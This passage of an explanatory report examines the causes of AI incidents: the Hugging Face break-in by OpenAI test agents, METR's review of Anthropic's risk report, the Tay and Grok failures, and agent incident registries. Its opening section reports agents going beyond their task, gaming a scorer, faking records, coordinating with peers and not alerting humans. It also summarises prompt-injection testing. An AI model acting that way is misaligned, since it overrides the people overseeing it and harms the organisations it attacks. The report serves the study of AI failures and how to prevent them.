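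California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also blames the company. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that the state alleges the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents and rejected the idea that people could shift the blame for it onto machines. The state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer.

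These are allegations, and they are more about who is responsible than about how the break-in happened. If a dog bites someone, its owner is responsible, but the owner still has to think about what the dog wants. OpenAI could be entirely to blame for the break-in even if its agents had developed aims of their own.

There is some evidence that they had. METR and Redwood Research found that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 21 cited helping their peers or the group as a reason. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. Their behavior resembles what Yampolskiy warned about in groups, but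 the agents had cheated earlier, so it is doubtful that each would have been safe alone.

Few agents showed restraint. One recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

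However, OpenAI had given the agents their main aim. In the same sample, 97 of the 100 sought information about the scorer or access to it so that they could pass the test. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treats the attack as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign to them. An agent determined to pass a test by any means is misaligned, but it did not invent that goal itself.

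There is also little sign of the long-term concealment that Yampolskiy imagined. About 7 percent of the agents' records contained faked entries, all of them small experiments meant to help fool the scorer. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A typical example of the worst cases was a misleading description of malicious code. The agents mostly described their plans openly in reasoning that OpenAI could have read, but the company had focused its monitoring on coding work rather than research tests.

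By agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. That model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

On this evidence, the break-in began with poor design. OpenAI's training and tests produced the behaviour, and better ones would probably have prevented it. But treating the agents as an ordinary design fault would have been a bad way to contain them. OpenAI rebuilt the shared server in early July after the agents had damaged it, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Unlike snow that interferes with a sign reader, the agents adapted after the repair. OpenAI's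 new security plan assumes that any part of its research system may be compromised, as a company would when preparing for intruders.

Anthropic discovered that its models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the most serious incidents by asking what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators could miss the impossible tasks if they asked only about motives, or the agents' loyalty to each other if they asked only about design.

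### Low risk because of limited abilities

In October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

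A simple calculation shows why the reason for the low risk matters. Let $m$ be the chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe, and $c$ the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The risk is

$$R = m \times c$$

If $c$ is 1 in 100,000, then $R$ cannot exceed 1 in 100,000, whatever the value of $m$, even if the model is certain to try. If a more capable model raises $c$ to 1 in 100, showing that $R$ is still that low requires evidence that $m$ is below 1 in 1,000, and METR's review suggests that such evidence does not yet exist. These numbers are invented, and a real model would have many chances to try.

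Defining safety by known sources of failure suggests that a system becomes safe when developers remove corrupted data, correct the design and keep out attackers. But according to METR, Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly for a reason not on that list, which will weaken as models improve, even if nobody introduces a new fault. A developer could also check for all three problems, find none and still not know whether a model was misaligned, because the checks might be unable to detect misalignment.

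A system's limited abilities don't protect people from other harms in the same way. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm so far has been only weakly related to how capable a model is. Starbucks's scheduling program could disrupt thousands of lives even though it could only assign shifts.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind, has separate categories for several of these harms. It covers severe harm from very capable AI and divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, mainly according to who, if anyone, knowingly acts against the developer's wishes. The examples in the table are not from the paper.

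| Area | What happens | Example | Place in the three-source definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user does harm that the developer did not intend | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices | None, if the system works as built |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | The break-in at Hugging Face | Poor design |
| Mistakes | The AI system does harm without knowing that it will | A sign reader misses a stop sign in snow | Corrupted data or poor design |
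| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and correcting any one of them would not prevent the harm | Pupils gradually learn less | None |

The division helps in choosing a defence. The developer has to plan for a hostile user to defend against misuse, and for a hostile model to defend against misalignment. Ordinary testing can find many mistakes because nothing is trying to hide them. Structural risks may need new laws or institutions. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

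The four areas are less useful for deciding where to make a repair. Agents might attack a company because their training rewarded cheating or because someone had poisoned their data. Both could count as misalignment, but the developer would have to change the scoring in the first case and find the bad records in the second.

Some cases also fit none of the areas well. A nudify app is not misuse in this sense, because its developer wants the same thing as its users. Starbucks's schedules were not a structural risk, since the company could have changed them on its own. They come closest to a mistake, but it was the company's mistake about its workers. Even a program with full information about the consequences of every shift would have produced the same schedules if Starbucks had still set it to minimise labour costs.

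## What incident records show about the sources of failure

Failures can be sorted by source only if someone can find out what caused them. The behaviour people see is often a poor guide to the cause, as with the misread stop sign.

### Three chatbot failures with different causes

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young people, on Twitter. It was soon posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that the company deleted as many as 96,000 of its tweets. In some of the offensive tweets Tay was repeating users' words at their request, but it had composed others itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which it did not identify.

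The tweets that Tay repeated on request are easy to explain because the requests were public. The other tweets could have come from what Tay learned in hostile conversations, from its original training data or from weak filters. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says that about 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, the company's earlier chatbot. This suggests that Tay's users were part of the problem, but the comparison is weak evidence because XiaoIce had a different language and audience.

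Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began raising the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, showed it a photograph from a dog show, it replied on the same topic. She told Newsday (2025) that someone had clearly "hard-coded" the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary but Grok's made nearly identical points.

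Golbeck's test was good evidence that something was steering every reply, but it could not show who had done it or why. Nearly two days after the change, xAI said that an employee had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that xAI did not name the person or disclose how the model had been changed. Grok produced the supposed wording of the instruction, but this was not reliable evidence because language models often make things up.

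On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes several explanations given in the first two days. The previous weekend, xAI had told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. An expert at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, pointed to Grok's training on posts from X, many of them false. Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. Poor design, bad data and hacking were all plausible causes of the posts.

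On 11 July xAI gave a more specific explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. An update late on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers identified the harmful lines through *ablation*, removing parts of a system to see what changes. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Others told it to be engaging and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts.

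To run an ablation, engineers can give the chatbot the same 1,000 posts with and without a certain line. If hateful replies fall from 30 to 2 without it, the line probably matters. But if either of two lines is enough to cause the problem, removing one at a time will change nothing, so engineers also have to test combinations. The Engadget account includes no such figures, and outsiders could not repeat the tests without the same model and code. The old line about causing offence also resembles the published instruction about political incorrectness, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much each contributed.

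| Case | What people saw | Most useful evidence | Where the main fault probably entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Racist tweets | Public requests to repeat offensive text | Users' deliberate input, helped by weak design |
| Grok, May 2025 | One political topic in unrelated replies | Nearly identical answers, then xAI's investigation | An employee's change to the instructions |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | xAI's tests with instructions removed | A faulty update |

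Tay's tweets and Grok's posts in July looked alike, but blocking hostile users would not have removed the old instructions from Grok. The May case is harder to classify because an unauthorised change by an insider counts as hacking if the insider meant to make the system misbehave, and xAI did not disclose a motive. In February 2025 another employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said this employee had thought the change would help. In both cases the company needed a review process that one person could not bypass.

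The public depends on the developers for the most important evidence about the Tay failure and both Grok failures. Even a developer may be unsure of the cause, as OpenAI was after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### The AI Incident Database

Most public knowledge of AI failures comes from collections of news reports. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports by March 2026 (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). An incident in the database is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part.

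Hoffmann developed her six mechanisms of harm by closely studying more than 200 of these incidents. That group was not a random sample, so in October 2025 she reported checking the mechanisms against 200 randomly chosen incidents.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | An app makes fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user does harm that the developer did not intend | Trolls report innocent TikTok posts until software removes them |
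| Attack | Someone interferes with the system | A user gets past a chatbot's safeguards to obtain criminal advice |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or gives biased results | Faulty face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest |
| Failure of human oversight | People and the system fail as a team | A driver reacts too late when the car hands back control |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the place where it is used | A shop's search engine ranks vaccine misinformation above accurate books |

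Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. Allowing for the size of the sample, AI failure probably plays a part in 38 to 51 percent of the incidents in the database. An incident can have several mechanisms, so the counts for all six add up to more than 200.

The 89 cases do not show how many failures came from corrupted data and how many from poor design, because "AI failure" covers both. For example, in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. This gap is strong evidence that something was wrong, but it could have come from records that misstated what people had done, a badly chosen objective or a poor choice of questions, and each would need a different repair.

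In another 48 incidents, about a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann knew too little about the AI system to tell misuse from harm by design. The three-source definition leaves out both mechanisms, so these incidents fall outside it either way, unless a fault or an attack also played a part.

Hoffmann also found that most incidents were unintentional, though this partly reflects her rule of treating borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. Most of the attacks in the database took place in experiments and harmed nobody.

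### Attacks and accidents involving agents

The Agent Incident Registry, published in September 2026, separates harm that occurred from harm that someone only showed to be possible. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including news reports, court records and security advisories, and found 602 candidate records. Merging duplicates left 487.

They sorted the records by how each event came to light. In a *responsible disclosure*, someone who finds a weakness reports it so that the maker can fix it, as happened with EchoLeak. The last two columns of the table count only cases in which a generative AI agent took the action itself, so they leave out, for example, driverless vehicles and cases in which a person acted on a chatbot's bad advice.

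| Type of event | All records | With real harm | Actions by generative agents | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

Accidents make up only 19 percent of all records, but they account for 87 of the 184 with real harm, almost as many as attacks in the wild. These accidents include the Replit deletion. For agents, at least, a safety programme that dealt only with hacking would miss about half of the recorded harm.

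Overall, 38 percent of the records involve real harm, but that share depends heavily on how much security researchers publish. If they had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations of the same kind, it would have fallen to 24 percent with no change in the number of attacks or accidents. A single website supplied 75 of the 336 records of actions by generative agents, and none of them involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share with real harm in this group from 24 to 31 percent.

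Only five of the 92 failures without an adversary caused no harm, but near-accidents are less likely to be reported, so agents' mistakes may cause harm less often than this suggests. An agent that almost deletes a company's database, for example, usually doesn't make the news. Security researchers customarily publish weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but there is no equally strong custom of reporting near-accidents.

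Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, the test made up entirely of attacks. Its 1,054 cases combine 62 attacks with 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use. In each case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the test measures whether the agent obeys it. The researchers described these cases in the same terms as their records and found that the cases covered only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

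InjecAgent therefore does not test for failures like the 38 events in which a generative agent failed without an adversary. To cover them, a tester would have to vary ordinary conditions, such as the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the files and the chances of recovering from a mistake. Kumar and colleagues add that testers should not use the number of records of each kind to decide how many tests to write, because the registry does not measure how often failures happen.

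One person made or settled the registry's original labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so the second reviewer's agreement is not independent evidence. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. The registry excludes programs that only rank people or decide who is eligible, so it cannot be used to study cases like the cuts to home care in Arkansas.

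### Sorting by actor, intent and timing

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,600 descriptions of AI risks, sorts causes by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether the cause arose before or after release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces this scheme back to Yampolskiy's grid. MIT also sorts risks into seven subject areas with 24 subdivisions. Its AI Incident Tracker applies both schemes to cases from the AI Incident Database.

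The number of repository entries on a risk reflects how widely writers have discussed it, which may have little to do with how often the risk causes harm. The tracker comes closer to measuring harm because its cases are reported events.

Sorting incidents by actor, intent and timing helps show who has to act and when a check might have worked, but it does not separate corrupted data from poor design. An annotator who mislabels a stop sign and a developer who forgets to test in snow both fall under "human, unintentional, before release". The users who attacked Tay and the employee who changed Grok's instructions would both fall under "human, intentional, after release", although Microsoft had to defend against strangers and xAI had to control its own staff. In the July case, an analyst could reasonably name either the engineers or the chatbot as the actor.

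The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme is closer to the three-source definition because it records technical causes, such as too little training data. Analysts mark each cause as "known" or "potential", which helps when evidence is limited. The AI Incident Database hosts this scheme and several others, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

Technical labels can also be too broad to guide a repair. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which the scheme attributed to "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might have learned whether, for example, the people rating its answers had poor instructions. Ezell and colleagues also cite two crashes of the same kind of self-driving car, one after it braked unexpectedly and the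 other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could attribute both to distribution shift, even though the engineers would have to fix different things.

### What the counts cannot show

The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, who prefer striking events and subjects already in the news. Hoffmann thinks integration harm may be underrepresented for this reason. Suppose that in one year 1,000 scheduling programs disrupt workers' lives and 100 people misuse voice generators. If the press reports 1 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, the database will contain 10 scheduling cases and 30 voice cases. Misuse will look three times as common as integration harm when it is one-tenth as common.

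Combining databases doesn't remove the bias if they all rely on the press. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined 9,705 entries from three collections to study how organisations respond to AI incidents. They used one media article for each entry and could classify the response in 6,893 of them. They warn that their data show what the press reported, not whether an organisation made a promised repair or whether the repair worked.

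None of these collections records how often people use each system without trouble, so their totals can't show which systems fail most often per task. For example, a browser agent with five recorded accidents in one million tasks would have 25 times as many per task as a coding agent with 20 in 100 million, despite its lower total. A rise in the total over time is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect more dangerous systems, more use or more reporting.

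The recorded events also differ greatly in size. Kumar and colleagues give one record to an entire hacking campaign, however many victims it has, and one to a single deleted database. An entry in the AI Incident Database can also cover one harm or many. This avoids counting the same story twice, but half of the records may not account for half of the victims.

The registry's 487 records often lack technical detail. For 390 of them, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked, and none of the 487 has usable information about how much access the agent had to its tools. Kumar and colleagues could therefore confirm that an accident had happened but often could not test whether tighter permissions would have prevented it.

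Intent is even harder to establish. Hoffmann notes that many harms fall between an accident and a deliberate act, because a developer neglected to consider the consequences or recklessly ignored obvious ones. Uber chose to disable the emergency braking on the test car that killed someone in Tempe, though it did not intend anyone to die. Recording that case as "unintentional" would hide the decision that most needed correcting. Hoffmann suggests that future studies divide intent into finer grades, but investigators would then need evidence of what managers knew, which companies rarely publish.

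### What better reports would contain

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. *System factors*, such as training data and standing instructions, affect many uses of the agent. *Contextual factors*, such as a malicious web page or a broken tool, are specific to a situation. *Cognitive errors* occur when the agent overlooks or misinterprets information, chooses badly or carries out a plan incorrectly. An investigator using this scheme can attribute one incident to all three.

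The scheme also lists the evidence needed to test each explanation. Activity logs would contain everything the model received and produced, including its written reasoning. They might have shown which conversations came before the offensive tweets that Tay wrote on its own. A log of changes to the system could have led investigators to the update behind Grok's behaviour in July 2025. Records of an agent's tools would show what it could change and what errors the tools returned. For a serious incident, Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have secure access to the same version of the model so they can recreate the failure.

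Logs contain private information, and companies keep them for a limited time. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days would have been enough for the Grok posts, which people noticed immediately, but some faults take much longer to appear. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when an investigation begins or when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. Public reports could contain edited logs, while investigators see fuller ones. A model's written reasoning is useful but does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators need to compare it with what the agent did.

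Companies also have to report incidents quickly, often before anyone knows the cause. Under the EU's AI Act, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

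Under the European Commission's reporting template, an initial report describes what went wrong and the likely cause, and a final report gives the definite cause. Sidhu and colleagues contrast this with proposals from CSET and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which use detailed categories from the start. Detailed categories make reports easier to compare, but the July 2025 Grok case supports the Commission's approach. On 9 July, Musk blamed Grok's readiness to obey users, and two days later xAI blamed old instructions. A regulator who had accepted the first explanation as final would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

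Records of near misses would add evidence that the press seldom provides. Aviation and other dangerous industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident mostly covers events that have already caused harm. Requiring companies to report every near miss could overwhelm regulators, especially if people had to read each report. Automatic monitoring alone would not be enough. In a study of cloud services for generative AI cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Some harms are visible only to the people they affect, who may not know that an AI system was involved or where to report the harm.
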